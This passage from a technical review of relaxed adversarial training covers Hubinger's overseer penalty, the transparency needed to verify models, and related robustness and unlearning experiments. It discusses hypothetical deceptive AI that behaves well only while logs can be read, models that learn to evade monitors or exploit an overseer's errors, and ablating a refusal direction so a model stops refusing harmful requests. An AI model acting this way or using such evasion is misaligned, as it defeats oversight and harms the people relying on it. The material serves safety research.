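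Strictly, probability theory does not cover uncertainty about mathematical facts, because a conjecture is either true or false. Hubinger suggested asking the overseer to price a bet instead. The contract pays one dollar if M behaves unacceptably on an input that fits the description, and refunds the price if the input does not fit. An overseer who considers 90 cents a fair price is in effect giving a conditional probability of 0.9.

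### When the product equals the true failure rate

With correct probabilities, the product can never exceed the true probability of unacceptable behaviour. Multiplying the probability of the description by the probability of failure given the description yields the probability that both happen at once:

$$P(\alpha)\,P(C\mid\alpha)=P(C\text{ and }\alpha)=P(C)-P(C\text{ and not }\alpha)\;\le\;P(C)$$

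The shortfall is the probability of a failure that does not fit the description. Suppose the payment system receives a million inputs and diverts money on 1,200 of them, so the true failure rate is 0.0012. A thousand inputs contain convincing evidence about the logs, and the system fails on 900 of them. The other 300 failures happen when the auditors, rather than the logs, are out of action.

| Description | Share of inputs that fit | Failure rate among them | Product |
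|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can read the logs | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.0009 |
| The logs or the auditors are out of action | 0.005 | 0.24 | 0.0012 |
| Any input | 1 | 0.0012 | 0.0012 |
| An input on which M behaves unacceptably | 0.0012 | 1 | 0.0012 |

In a footnote, Hubinger wrote that the product equals the true rate if and only if some allowed description fits exactly the inputs on which the model fails. Readers pointed out that this condition is too strict. The second and third descriptions in the table each fit many harmless inputs and still give the true rate. The product equals the true rate as long as the adversary's best description covers every failure, apart from failures of probability zero.

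The true product is therefore a lower bound, like the loss that projected gradient descent finds. An adversary that overlooks the auditors underestimates the danger by a quarter. But the trainer has only the overseer's estimates, which can be too high or too low. If the overseer estimates that the logs fail on one input in 100,000 instead of one in 1,000, the penalty drops to a hundredth of what it should be, even though the model hasn't changed.

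The descriptions in the bottom half of the table can be written without an adversary. "Any input" is always available and always gives the right answer, but the second factor is then the probability that the trainer wanted to know in the first place. With "an input on which M behaves unacceptably", that probability becomes the first factor instead. The adversary helps only if its description contains useful information about how the model fails. Otherwise, the overseer has to discover that information unaided.

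Hubinger gave two reasons to keep the adversary. The trainer can restrict it to descriptions that the overseer can easily check. The trainer can also reward it for finding descriptions that make failure likely, so it improves with practice. If the trainer rewarded only the second factor, the adversary could pick descriptions so narrow that they almost never apply. Rewarding the whole product would avoid this.

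The adversary could also be a separate system. Hubinger suggested a theorem prover that looks for an assumption from which it can prove that M fails on some input, and that is rewarded more for more probable assumptions. A system trained only on proofs might never learn enough about the world to deceive anyone. But the trainer would need some assurance about this second system too.

### How the penalty enters training

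The trainer combines the penalty with an ordinary loss. In the version closest to the 2019 post, M learns both to imitate Amp(M) and to lower Amp(M)'s estimate of the probability of catastrophe. In another version, M learns to maximise Amp(M)'s approval, and the trainer can include the penalty in the approval score. Hubinger warned that training on approval directly rewards M for fooling the person in the overseer, which might make M more likely to hide things from that person during oversight.

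A person's answer has no gradient, so the trainer cannot differentiate the penalty the way Kolter and Wong differentiate their bound. The trainer would have to treat the penalty as a reward in reinforcement learning, or train a model to predict it.

The overseer could instead inspect M from time to time without training on the result. Hubinger compared this with applying a penalty throughout training. With occasional checks, M might become deceptive between checks, and the overseer would then have to catch a model that was already trying to hide. A penalty could steer M away from deception before it begins. It also trains M to pass the check, whereas M might just keep failing occasional checks. But the penalty probably takes much more of the overseer's time, and M may learn to satisfy the overseer without becoming safe.

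Hubinger hoped that the overseer could steer M away from deception by enforcing a simpler property that rules it out, without having to recognise deception directly. The main candidate was myopia. A myopic model chooses each answer by a fixed standard, such as closeness to what Amp(M) would answer, and not by the answer's later consequences. It would therefore have no reason to behave well now in order to do something else later.

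### Who guards the overseer

The model being examined, M, is also part of the adversary, the checker and the probability estimates. If M is untrustworthy, its help in examining itself may be too. Hubinger called this the recursion problem.

Part of his answer was to keep people involved, at least early on, so that Amp(M) is more capable and better aligned than M. He also pointed out that oversight has to work only for the models that training passes through, not for every conceivable model. Even if a thoroughly deceptive model would defeat the overseer, the procedure can still succeed by keeping training from reaching one.

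A trainer could use an older version of the model, which it already trusts, to oversee newer ones. Suppose a model needs at least 1,001 training steps beyond the trusted version before it could deceive an overseer built from it. After 1,000 steps, the trainer has the overseer examine the latest model. If the overseer finds a problem, it does a binary search through the earlier versions to locate where the problem began, which takes about ten checks. The trainer then resumes from just before that point and changes the training to avoid the problem.

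The halving assumes that once a model becomes unacceptable, it stays that way. If M were unacceptable only between steps 300 and 400, a search that began at step 1,000 would find nothing wrong. The trainer must also know how many steps are safe, and Hubinger did not propose a way to measure this. The number depends on when a model could first fool the overseer, and that may be well after it first becomes unacceptable.

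Even an honest overseer has exploitable errors. FAR.AI argued in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* that all current machine learning systems are vulnerable to adversarial attack, and that this poses serious problems for existing alignment proposals. Its examples included game-playing systems that perform far better than any human. An overseer that relies on a neural network would probably have similar weaknesses, and M could find them without intending to, because training rewards any change that lowers the penalty. Human overseers help only if they notice the network's errors.

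### Four conditions for oversight

Suppose the overseer is trustworthy. It still has to turn an unacceptable model into an acceptable one, which Hubinger called the oversight problem. If ε is the highest probability of unacceptable behaviour that the trainer will tolerate, he required the following:

1. When the overseer puts the probability below ε, the true probability is below ε.
2. If a model's true probability is above ε, some description exists that would convince the overseer of this.
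3. The adversary can find such a description without too much difficulty.
4. There is a model, not too hard to find, for which the overseer can be confident that the probability is below ε.

To give reliable estimates, the overseer needs a clear idea of what counts as unacceptable, so the approach suits only failures that a person or system can learn to recognise. It also needs to know what inputs the model will receive in deployment, and it has to predict M's behaviour on inputs that nobody can produce.

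Hubinger thought the last of these might be more tractable than it looks. If M can't detect whether an input fits a description, that description shouldn't affect M's behaviour. The overseer therefore needs good estimates only for descriptions M can recognise, and Amp(M) should have information about those because it can query M.

A harder problem is that the system may know more about its deployment inputs than its testers do. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) considers a deceptive system that knows it will meet a particular input that gives it a good opportunity to cause harm. If the testers don't know about that input, their estimates will miss the danger. The centre hopes to learn what the system knows about its future inputs and include it in the estimate, but extracting that knowledge is itself an unsolved problem. As Hubinger noted, building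 an M that knows more about how deployment differs from training could also be risky, because M could use that knowledge to choose when to misbehave.

The two conditions about unacceptable models are easier to meet because the overseer can suspect any model it isn't convinced is safe, without having to prove that the model is dangerous. If parts of a model are unreadable, the adversary can describe any plausible failure that the readable parts don't rule out, and the overseer's estimate of the risk stays high.

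But the same suspicion makes it much harder for a good model to pass. Suppose ε is one in a million, and the overseer estimates that any model it cannot read has a one in a hundred chance of behaving unacceptably on a given input. Every unreadable model then fails the test, including the good ones. For a good model to pass, the overseer must be able to learn enough about its workings to lower that estimate ten-thousandfold. The model must also be competitive, meaning it costs little more to train than an unverified model and is about as capable. Hubinger considered the existence of such a model the most critical of the conditions.

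Certified training made some networks easy to verify but greatly reduced their accuracy. The reduction may be smaller when the training targets acceptability, which is a weaker requirement than correctness. This gives some reason for hope, but it isn't based on measurements.

### Models that would pass today and fail later

Some models could satisfy an overseer without being safe. Hubinger described one that behaves well only because its reasoning is limited. With more time to think or more information about its situation, it would conclude that deception served its goals. The overseer therefore has to assess the model as it is now and predict what it would become in every situation it might meet.

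Another model might learn its own version of the overseer's checker and consult it before acting. This could be harmless, since a conscientious employee also thinks about what the employer would object to. But the model might be using its version to find actions that the overseer would wrongly approve. The overseer would have to look for every difference between the model's version and its own. Hubinger thought a record of how the model learned its version would help determine whether its purpose was deception.

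A third case is a model M that runs its own learning process while in use. Even if M has the right aim and does not deceive anyone, the strategy it learns may not share these qualities. M's search for a strategy could even be a form of sabotage, if it favours strategies that serve M's goals over those of its trainers.

### Three routes to transparency

Nearly all of these conditions depend on how much the overseer can see inside M. Hubinger concluded that the scheme would mostly work if a good model could make itself readable enough without becoming much harder to train or much less capable. If no method could achieve this, he thought the 2019 version of the scheme was unlikely to work.

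He concluded that Amp(M) should know more about M than M does. It would need to know what M believes about the world, including things that never appear in M's answers, which conditions M's good behaviour depends on, what M would do in situations that nobody can construct, and what goal M pursues, if any. For the payment system, the crucial fact is that good behaviour depends on the belief that someone can read the logs.

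Hubinger distinguished three ways to get this knowledge. With transparency via inspection, the overseer uses tools to study a model after training. Transparency via training rewards the model during training for being readable. Transparency via architecture means designing the network so that its parts have known roles from the start. He expected developers to need some combination.

One combination would be to design the network with separate parts for its model of the world, its method of searching for actions and its goal. Inspection would confirm that each kind of content had stayed in its own part, and training would reward the network for keeping it there. The overseer could then check the goal directly, and would only have to confirm that the other parts did not favour some goals over others.

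One reader doubted that future models will separate into a world model, a search and a goal, because there are probably many ways to be intelligent without that structure. This objection does not affect the penalty itself, which requires some way of understanding M, but not necessarily one that divides it into these three parts.

In another design, the network would have no goal and would only predict, and a person would inspect its model of the world and decide what to do. A different reader asked how such a system could forecast a company's share price on the day of a product launch. To do it well, the system might have to work out whether the company's engineers could solve some technical problem, which means searching for a solution. Hubinger later accepted much the same point, writing that a world model that can identify the best action probably has to run some kind of optimisation.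 A predictor that searches for solutions may still be safer than a system that acts on them, but "no optimisation" would then be the wrong property to verify.

Hubinger also suggested ways to lower the demands on transparency. Developers could use M only on inputs that M classifies as typical of its training. They could also train several models and act only when all the models' outputs agree, so that a single good model would be enough to block an unacceptable action. If each of three models has a 50 per cent chance of being good, the chance that at least one is good is 87.5 per cent if they are independent, but only 50 per cent if they all succeed or fail together. The small language models from a single pretraining run had weaknesses to jailbreaks that matched almost perfectly, which suggests that independence would be hard to get without training each model from scratch.

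### Objections from readers

The penalty depends on the inputs M will receive in deployment, but those inputs depend partly on M, since a capable system changes the world it works in. M in turn depends on which descriptions the adversary chose during training. One reader worried that this circularity could make the adversary's choice unstable. If the adversary describes a problematic situation, training will reduce the problem, which may make the situation less likely to arise. A foresighted adversary would then have less reason to describe it, so training would not reduce the problem, and the situation would become likely again.

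The most convincing of the solutions the same reader suggested is to ask the overseer what would happen if training stopped now and the developers deployed the current M. The adversary's choice then has no effect on the situation it is trying to predict. This is also closer to ordinary adversarial training, where the inner search holds the parameters fixed. But the overseer must still answer a hard counterfactual question about a world containing M that will never exist in exactly that form. According to the reader, Hubinger had come to prefer dropping pseudo-inputs and inspecting M directly for a property such as myopia.

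Another objection is that the adversary has a harder job than the model. In computer science, finding a solution is usually harder than recognising one. M only has to recognise the situation in which it misbehaves when it arises, and may not know about it beforehand, whereas the adversary has to think of it in advance.

The reply is that a model that plans to misbehave under some condition must already represent that condition. The payment system has to be checking for evidence about its logs, so an adversary that can read the system's internals should be able to find what it is checking for. This resembles Christiano's argument that a malign failure must use machinery that already runs during training. Neither argument covers a model that would turn to deception only after more thought, because there is no plan to find yet. The reader who raised the objection asked whether this was the only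 exception and whether it was serious, and both questions seem to be open.

Another worry is that the scheme seems to require people to decide, before deployment, what would count as acceptable behaviour in future situations that they may be unable to understand. The suggested remedy was to include responsiveness to human feedback in the definition of acceptable behaviour, so that people could postpone many of their judgements until the situations arose.

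### What researchers have built so far

By 2020 the idea was common in plans for safe advanced AI, and five of the 11 proposals in Hubinger's overview use relaxed adversarial training. Practical work has mostly used the other forms of relaxation. Language-model attackers also write text, but they produce complete prompts that the trainer can run rather than descriptions of failures.

In September 2024, the Alignment Research Center still described relaxed adversarial training as "a high-level proposal". It is unclear whether anyone has built the full scheme since then. A trainer could easily run a crude version with a current language model in each role, because such models can describe dangerous situations and give probabilities. But the trainer would have no reason to trust those probabilities for situations that nobody can test.

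In its own research, the centre tries to calculate them from the network itself, and it expects its methods to provide the kind of relaxation that the proposal needs. In one method, the description is a bell-shaped distribution over inputs, and the adversary chooses its average and spread. A calculation follows the average and spread through the network, layer by layer, to estimate the probability that the output is catastrophic. The adversary picks the distribution that makes this estimate as high as possible, and the trainer updates the model to lower it, without either having to find a catastrophic input.

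This method resembles propagating interval bounds through a network, but it gives a best guess rather than a guarantee. It also makes a similar mistake, because it can ignore how earlier values were computed. Suppose one layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input, and the next layer computes the same function again and checks that the two answers match. They always match, so the true probability of a match is 1. A calculation that ignores how the first answer was computed treats the two answers as independent coin flips and returns 0.5. The interval bound of 2 for the tiny network came from the same kind of mistake.

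The Alignment Research Center considered the layer-by-layer framework fundamentally flawed for this and other reasons. At the time, its methods had not done better than importance sampling, an established technique of drawing extra samples from the inputs most likely to cause a failure. But it thought that even estimates that were wrong by a large factor could be enough to distinguish a harmless system from a deceptive one. A catastrophic action is complicated, so a harmless system will hardly ever take one by accident, while a deceptive system will sometimes take one deliberately when it misjudges whether it is being tested.

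The method also assumes a detector that can recognise catastrophic actions, which the centre did not know how to build. Its default plan was to use a weaker but trusted model, which would have more time to think, could question the stronger model about each part of its proposal, and would be told to flag anything it did not understand. Even a small chance of catching each catastrophe would be useful, because the estimate for a deceptive model would then stay above zero. But if the stronger model can find catastrophic actions that the detector has no chance of recognising, the stronger model can pass as harmless however good the estimate is.

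## Which models gradient descent reaches

D'Amour and colleagues trained fifty ImageNet networks that had almost the same accuracy on ordinary photographs but made different predictions on unfamiliar ones. An adversarial loss can help a trainer choose among such models because it changes which model gradient descent reaches, as well as how that model scores. Researchers have proved which model it reaches in the case of a linear classifier. For deep networks they mostly have to infer this from experiments, and for models that might learn to deceive they have little besides arguments.

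### How the adversary penalises large weights

A linear classifier multiplies each number in the input by a weight, adds up the results and answers "yes" if the total is positive. Let y be +1 when the right answer is "yes" and −1 when it is "no". The margin is y times the total, so it is positive when the classifier is right and large when the classifier is right and confident.

Suppose the adversary may change each number by up to ε. Changing the number xᵢ by δᵢ changes the margin by ywᵢδᵢ, and the most damaging choice lowers it by ε|wᵢ|. Each number has its own limit, so the adversary can do this to all of them at once. The worst-case margin is therefore

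$$\min_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon}\; y\,w\cdot(x+\delta)\;=\;y\,w\cdot x-\varepsilon\|w\|_1$$

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the weights without their minus signs. The toy model with the score 2x₁ − x₂ had a margin of 1.5 at the input (1, 0.5). With ε at 0.6, the formula gives 1.5 − 0.6 × 3 = −0.3, which is the score the search found.

If the limit applies to the Euclidean length of the whole change, the adversary's best change points directly opposite the weight vector. This subtracts ε‖w‖₂, where ‖w‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, about 2.24 for the toy model. Every way of measuring the change has a matching norm, or measure of size, for the weights.

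Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, write the resulting loss on one example as

$$\ln\!\big(1+e^{-y\,w\cdot x+\varepsilon\|w\|_1}\big)$$

A term that grows with the weights has replaced the "max". This resembles regularisation, in which the trainer adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the loss to keep the weights small. But here the term is inside the loss on each example, so its effect fades once the margin is large.

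The degree of resemblance depends on ε, as Li, Fang and colleagues proved in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (2019). If ε is too large for any linear classifier to classify every training example correctly under attack, there is a single best set of weights, which ordinary training with an explicit norm penalty of some strength would also reach. If ε is smaller, some classifier withstands every allowed change to the training data. The loss then approaches zero as that classifier's weights grow, so no finite set of weights is best.

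### Where gradient descent ends up

The case with no best weights is more interesting because large networks can usually fit their training data perfectly. Multiplying all the weights by ten makes every margin ten times larger and lowers the loss, but it does not change any answers. The answers depend only on the direction of the weights, meaning their sizes relative to each other.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) that ordinary gradient descent gradually turns the weights towards the max-margin direction, which puts the boundary between "yes" and "no" as far as possible from the nearest training points. As the weights grow, those points account for almost all of the remaining loss, because the loss on each example shrinks exponentially with its margin. Researchers call a tendency like this an implicit bias because it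 comes from the training procedure and appears nowhere in the loss.

Li and colleagues found the corresponding limit for adversarial training. It is the direction that solves

$$\max_{\|w\|_2=1}\;\min_i\;\big(y_i\,w\cdot x_i-\varepsilon\|w\|_1\big)$$

This is again a max-margin direction, but for a larger data set that replaces each training point with the whole allowed set around it.

With a Euclidean limit on the adversary, the subtracted term is ε‖w‖₂, which equals ε for every direction because the formula compares only weights with ‖w‖₂ = 1. The best direction is therefore unchanged, and adversarial training converges to the same one as ordinary training. It can converge much faster, though. With ε just below the largest value the data allow, the error in the direction after T steps shrinks roughly as 1/√T, compared with 1/log T for ordinary training.

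Adversarial training changes which classifier gradient descent reaches when the adversary can change each input by at most ε. The weights (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) have the same Euclidean length, but the adversary subtracts ε from the margin of the first and 1.41ε from the margin of the second. Adversarial training therefore favours classifiers that rely on a few inputs.

Feng and Paudice analyse a small example with two training points, (0.5, 0.25) and (0.5, 0.5), where the right answer to both is "yes" and ε is 0.25. Ordinary training turns the weights towards the direction (2, 1). Adversarial training turns them towards (1, 0), which ignores the second number, because the adversary can reduce that number to zero in the first point. Both classifiers get both points right under every allowed change, so their worst-case accuracy is the same. But the classifier with weights (2, 1) starts to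 fail once each number can change by 0.42, compared with 0.5 for the one with weights (1, 0).

The turn is extremely slow. Feng and Paudice proved that the error in the direction shrinks as ln ln t / ln t, where t is the number of steps, and that in this example it shrinks no faster. With a step size of 1, the second weight is still about a fifth as large as the first after a million steps.

Li and colleagues' proof required steps that become exponentially small as the number of inputs grows, which nobody uses in practice. Feng and Paudice's proof covers any constant step size, but they also found that with large steps, the adversarial training loss can keep rising from time to time forever, whereas the ordinary training loss falls steadily after an initial unstable period. On any data set where the adversarial loss can approach zero, it eventually does. But for any number of steps chosen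 in advance, there is a data set on which the loss is still well above zero after that many steps.

### When the optimiser suits a different adversary

Gradient descent tends towards solutions with a small ‖w‖₂, but an adversary that can change each input number by a limited amount does more damage when ‖w‖₁ is large. In *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*, Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024) studied how this mismatch affects accuracy on new examples under attack.

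Suppose the true rule depends on only k of the d numbers in the input. In the bound on the error, the adversary's contribution grows with √(kd) if the trainer keeps ‖w‖₂ small, but only with k if the trainer keeps ‖w‖₁ small. When k is 10 and d is 1,000, √(kd) is 100, ten times k. If the rule depends on all the numbers, the two contributions are equal, and keeping ‖w‖₂ small can be the better choice. So the right bias depends on the data as well as the adversary.

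These are upper bounds, but simulations agreed with them. On one artificial data set, several training algorithms generalised about equally well without an adversary. With an adversary, gradient descent did worse than coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time and tends towards a small ‖w‖₁. Tsilivis and colleagues also tried writing each weight as the difference of two squares and training the numbers being squared. The classifier could still express exactly the same rules, but gradient descent now reached one that generalised better under attack. In deep image networks, they found evidence that the choice of algorithm matters more as the adversary's limit grows.

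Much less has been proved about deep networks in general. Bai, Gautam and colleagues point out in *Practical Convex Formulations of One-hidden-layer Neural Network Adversarial Training* that neither the inner search nor the outer update is guaranteed to converge. For networks with one hidden layer, they avoid this by training on a convex upper bound, which has no local minima that aren't global. The term ε‖v‖₁ reappears in their formulation for each of the network's weight vectors v. It is how far a unit's input must stay from zero so that no allowed change to the data can switch the unit on or off.

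Most other results cover homogeneous networks, in which scaling all the parameters by a factor scales the output by a power of that factor. *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2019) shows that ordinary training turns the parameters towards a stationary point of the max-margin problem. Such a point satisfies the usual calculus conditions for a maximum but may not have the largest margin. *Implicit Bias of Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, by Lyu and Zhu, extends this kind of analysis to adversarial training.

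A large margin does not guarantee robustness. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir identified data for which every stationary point of the max-margin problem is a two-layer network that misclassifies slightly changed inputs, even though robust networks that fit the same data exist. Ordinary training on such data therefore does not reach the robust networks, however long it runs.

### One strong feature and a hundred weak ones

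In the examples so far, the adversarial loss shifts weight from some inputs to others. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a case where this shift lowers accuracy on unperturbed data.

The answer y is again +1 or −1. One strong feature equals y 95 per cent of the time and −y otherwise. Each of 100 weak features is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0.3y and standard deviation 1, so its sign matches y only about 62 per cent of the time.

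The weak features are much more useful together. Averaging all 100 reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 1/√100 = 0.1, so the mean of 0.3 is three standard deviations from zero. A classifier that predicts the sign of the average is right 99.9 per cent of the time, and ordinary training finds a classifier like this.

If the adversary can move every feature by up to 0.6, it shifts each weak feature against the right answer, and the mean of their average falls from 0.3 to −0.3. The classifier is then right 0.1 per cent of the time. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.6 cannot change its sign.

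| Classifier | No attack | Shift of 0.1 | Shift of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the weak features | 99.9% | 97.7% | 0.1% |
| Strong feature alone | 95% | 95% | 95% |

Adversarial training keeps only the strong feature because of the norm penalty. A positive weight w on a weak feature adds 0.3w to the margin on average, but the adversary subtracts 0.6w, leaving an average contribution of −0.3w, plus noise. The lower margin and the noise both raise the expected logistic loss, so the best weight is zero. The strong feature still contributes 0.4 per unit of weight when it is right, which is 95 per cent of the time.

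Tsipras and colleagues proved a similar result for another common loss, assuming the weak features are slightly stronger, with a mean of at least 0.4. Ordinary training then gives over 99 per cent accuracy without an attack and under 1 per cent with one. Adversarial training gives 95 per cent in both cases.

By setting a limit on the adversary, the trainer in effect chooses which features the model can rely on. Against a shift of 0.1, for example, the weak features still add 0.2 per unit of weight, so using them helps.

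In this example, any classifier with an error rate of δ on unaltered inputs has an accuracy of at most 19δ under attack, so the lost accuracy does not come from poor optimisation or a shortage of data. A classifier with 99 per cent accuracy on unaltered inputs has at most 19 per cent under attack, and one with 96 per cent has at most 76 per cent.

### Evidence from real images

Tsipras and colleagues tested whether real images resemble this example, first using linear classifiers that told handwritten fives from sevens. Ordinary training gave some weight even to pixels that were only weakly correlated with the label, while adversarial training gave no weight to pixels whose correlation fell below a threshold. When they removed the weakly correlated pixels and trained in the ordinary way, the classifier was also robust. As they put pixels back, accuracy rose and robustness fell.

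For deep networks, Tsipras and colleagues looked at which pixels most affect the loss on a given picture. In ordinary networks, these pixels looked like random noise, while in adversarially trained networks they followed edges and other features that a person would use. The researchers also let the adversary make much larger changes than it could in training. The pictures that fooled ordinary networks looked like noisy versions of the originals, but those that fooled adversarially trained networks often looked like members of the wrong class. Tsipras and colleagues called these experiments exploratory, and the results rest on people's impressions of pictures. But the results are hard to explain unless the two kinds of network use different evidence.

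*Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) reviews another experiment, which tested whether the noise contains real information. Researchers altered pictures so that a network misclassified them, labelled them with the network's wrong answers, and trained a new network on the result. Nearly every label looked wrong to a person, but the new network classified ordinary test pictures much better than chance. It could only have learned this from the alterations, so the patterns that an adversary exploits must also be useful for classifying normal pictures. The review describes adversarial training as a filter that removes such patterns from the training data, though it acknowledges that nobody had precisely defined which features count as robust.

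*Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) analyzes a mathematical model of images that contain both robust patterns and patterns an adversary can exploit. It proves that, in this model, ordinary gradient descent mainly learns the exploitable patterns, while adversarial training weakens these and strengthens the robust ones.

If the filter removes useful information, accuracy on unaltered pictures should fall. The eight-point loss in Mądry and colleagues' network on CIFAR-10 fits this account, and so does the effect of data set size. Tsipras and colleagues found that with few training pictures, adversarial training could improve ordinary accuracy, especially on handwritten digits, presumably because the altered pictures served as extra data. The benefit disappeared with more pictures, and on the full data sets adversarial training lowered accuracy, with larger drops for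 stronger adversaries. Mixing unaltered pictures into the training did not prevent these drops.

This doesn't prove that photograph classifiers must lose accuracy to become robust. People recognise objects accurately and are not fooled by tiny changes to pixels, so a classifier that is both accurate and robust may exist. Tsipras and colleagues reply that current networks may get some of their accuracy from fragile patterns, in which case training them not to use those patterns will still lower their accuracy.

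### Does training remove a behaviour or cover it?

When an image classifier drops a feature, the set of features it can use changes. People training a language model usually want to remove something it can already do, such as explaining how to make a weapon. Gradient descent can lower the loss either by dismantling that ability or by adding something that stops the model from using it. The resulting models may give the same answers in every test with ordinary prompts.

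Sheshadri and colleagues looked for the difference by trying to restore forgotten knowledge. They trained Zephyr-7B to forget potentially dangerous facts about biology and hacking, using two methods. Gradient ascent makes the model worse at predicting documents on those subjects, and RMU scrambles the activations that such documents produce. They used each method with and without latent adversarial training (LAT), in which an adversary perturbs the activations to restore the knowledge. Then they retrained each model on just two of the forgotten documents, up to 20 times, and gave it a multiple-choice exam.

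On average, the models without LAT closed 74.7 per cent of the gap between their score after forgetting and the original model's score, while those with LAT closed 59.9 per cent. Two documents cannot teach a model a whole subject, so both sets of models must still have had most of the knowledge.

The evidence that LAT removes more of it is weaker than these averages suggest. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly, and random guessing would get about 25% right.

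| Exam and method | Original | After forgetting | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, gradient ascent | 62.5 | 37.4 | 63.0 |
| Biology, gradient ascent with LAT | 62.5 | 26.9 | 55.4 |
| Hacking, RMU | 43.2 | 28.4 | 35.0 |
| Hacking, RMU with LAT | 43.2 | 24.4 | 31.0 |

The models with LAT gained at least as many points from retraining as the models without it. The LAT models regained a smaller share of the gap because they started lower and had more to regain. They still knew less after retraining, or at least showed less, but they had started so close to the level of guessing that the exam could not measure how thoroughly they had forgotten. Retraining for 20 rounds on two documents is also a weak attack, so the figures are only a minimum for what a determined person could recover.

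In another experiment, Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B to forget the Harry Potter books, then tried to extract the knowledge indirectly. With a summary of the books in the prompt, the original model scored 57.5 on a 100-point scale of familiarity with them. The model trained to forget scored 11.6, and adding LAT lowered this to 3.9. LAT also lowered familiarity scores when the questions were in Spanish, but it reduced the score on a general knowledge exam by nearly two points. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that their results support, but do not yet confirm, the hypothesis that LAT removes the mechanisms behind unwanted behaviour.

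Earlier research had found that language models represent the decision to refuse a request largely along a single direction in their activations. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) compared this representation in three versions of Llama-2-7B. One had only its developer's ordinary safety training, another had further training with perturbed embeddings, and the third had further training with LAT.

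They gave each version 100 harmful and 100 harmless instructions and recorded its activations in layer 14. The average difference between the two groups gave a refusal direction r, which they scaled to length 1. They then removed this direction from every activation x in the model by computing

$$x' = x-(r\cdot x)\,r$$

and tested the model on 520 harmful requests. The version with embedding perturbations still refused 38.1 per cent of them, the one with ordinary safety training 20.4 per cent, and the LAT version only 16.9 per cent.

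LAT had therefore not made refusal harder to switch off and, if anything, had concentrated it in fewer directions. Two directions accounted for about 74 per cent of the variation in the differences between harmful and harmless instructions, compared with 54 per cent after ordinary safety training. The refusal direction from the LAT model was also the most effective at switching off refusal in all three versions. However, the LAT model withstood directions taken from the other versions somewhat better than those versions did.

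The gap between 16.9 and 20.4 per cent could be due to chance, since the margins of error overlap. The contrast with embedding perturbations is much clearer. These results come from one small model and cover only untargeted LAT with perturbations at a single layer. Still, when one subtraction stops a model from refusing five harmful requests in six, the simplest explanation is that training had hidden the harmful behaviour without removing it. An attacker needs access to the model's internals to make that subtraction, so hiding the behaviour may be enough for a model that outsiders can reach only through prompts. It is less reassuring for a developer who worries about what the model itself might do in a situation that nobody tested.

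### The path of training

These experiments start from a model that already has the unwanted behaviour. Hubinger's case for relaxed adversarial training depends on acting before that behaviour appears, since the overseer's penalty only has to work on the models that training passes through.

Early in training, the model has learned too little about its overseer to mislead it. If the overseer can recognise the beginnings of deceptive planning then, every change that strengthens them increases the penalty, so training moves the model in another direction.

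The linear classifiers partly support this reasoning, since many directions fit the training data equally well and a small change to the loss determines which one gradient descent approaches. But in Feng and Paudice's example, the classifier still had not finished turning toward that direction after a million steps. A penalty that would eventually steer a model away from deception won't help if the model learns to deceive first.

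The argument also assumes that signs of deception appear before the ability to hide them. That is plausible for a network that starts from random parameters and is trained with the penalty from the start. It is less plausible for safety training, which developers usually apply to a language model already trained on a lot of text about how people train and test such models.

### Training on the detector's signal

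One reader of Hubinger's proposal raised a more basic objection. If training would have produced a misaligned system, and the developers add a detector of unacceptable behaviour to the loss, training will instead produce a system that the detector approves of. That system may be acceptable, but if it isn't, the developers have made its faults harder to find.

Suppose 1,000 training runs would produce 900 good models and 100 deceptive ones, and a detector catches 90 of the deceptive ones with no false alarms. If the developers discard those 90, about 1 per cent of the remaining 910 models are deceptive. They could instead train the 90 until the detector no longer flags them. If this makes all 90 honest, 1 per cent of the 1,000 models are deceptive. If all 90 only learn to evade the detector, 10 per cent are deceptive, and the detector flags none of them.

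Gradient descent tends to make whichever change is easier, which can be the wrong one. In catastrophic overfitting, a network gets better at resisting the attack used in training while its accuracy against a stronger attack falls to zero. This happens even though the network has no goals and is not hiding anything. Researchers have since found that language models trained against a monitor can also learn to misbehave in ways the monitor misses.

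Christiano, who suggested using transparency tools to find failures and then training on them, gave much the same warning. He wrote that after many rounds of selection, developers might have removed exactly the failures they could understand and left the ones they could not. He would therefore train on what the tools reveal only if he had a great deal of faith in them. In his view, developers with any doubts about the tools should treat one potentially catastrophic failure as a near miss and seriously rework the project.

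Hubinger agreed that this was one of the main concerns. The detector only has to work before the model becomes deceptive, when nothing is deliberately trying to trick it. Gradient descent could still fit the detector's quirks, much as it can fit the quirks of a training set. Hubinger considered this an ordinary overfitting problem and expected it to be solvable, especially if the detector checks for a simple property that rules out deception.

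Ordinary overfitting can be severe enough to reduce accuracy to zero, but it is much easier to discover than deception. Rice and colleagues detected robust overfitting by attacking images held out of training. Developers could likewise keep a second detector out of the loss and use it only occasionally. A model that has merely overfitted to the first detector has no reason to behave differently when the second is used. A deceptive model has a reason if it can tell that someone is checking, so a clean result from the second detector is weaker evidence once the model may be capable of deception.

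## Training against rare failures and measuring what remains

After adversarial training, developers still need to know how often the model fails. The simplest way to find out is to run it on many ordinary inputs and count the failures. If the count is zero, the model may be safe, or its failures may be too rare for the test to catch.

### What a clean test record shows

Hubinger worked out how much a clean record should reassure a developer. Suppose a model has the same unknown probability p of behaving acceptably at every step, whatever happened at earlier steps. Before any testing, the developer treats all values of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. After n steps without a failure, values near 1 become much more likely, and the probability density of p is (n + 1)pⁿ. The chance that the next m steps are all acceptable is the average of pᵐ over this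 density:

$$\int_0^1 (n+1)\,p^{n}\,p^{m}\,dp=\frac{n+1}{m+n+1}$$

The chance of at least one failure is therefore

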